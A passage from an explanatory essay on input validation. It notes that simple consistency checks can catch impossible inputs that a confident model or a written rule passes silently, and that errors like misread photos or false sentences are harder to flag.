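and the probability of rejection is almost exactly one. The model is more confident about this impossible applicant than about any real one. The written rule also rejects the applicant, and it gives no warning either.

A one-line check that rejects ratios above 2 would catch the mistake in both systems. Similarly, Horizon could have rejected a delivery number it had already recorded. Programmers can add such checks wherever somebody can state what a valid input or a consistent result looks like. Usually nobody can state this for a misread photograph or a false sentence in a long answer, so the warning has to come from another model's estimate or from a person who already knows the answer.
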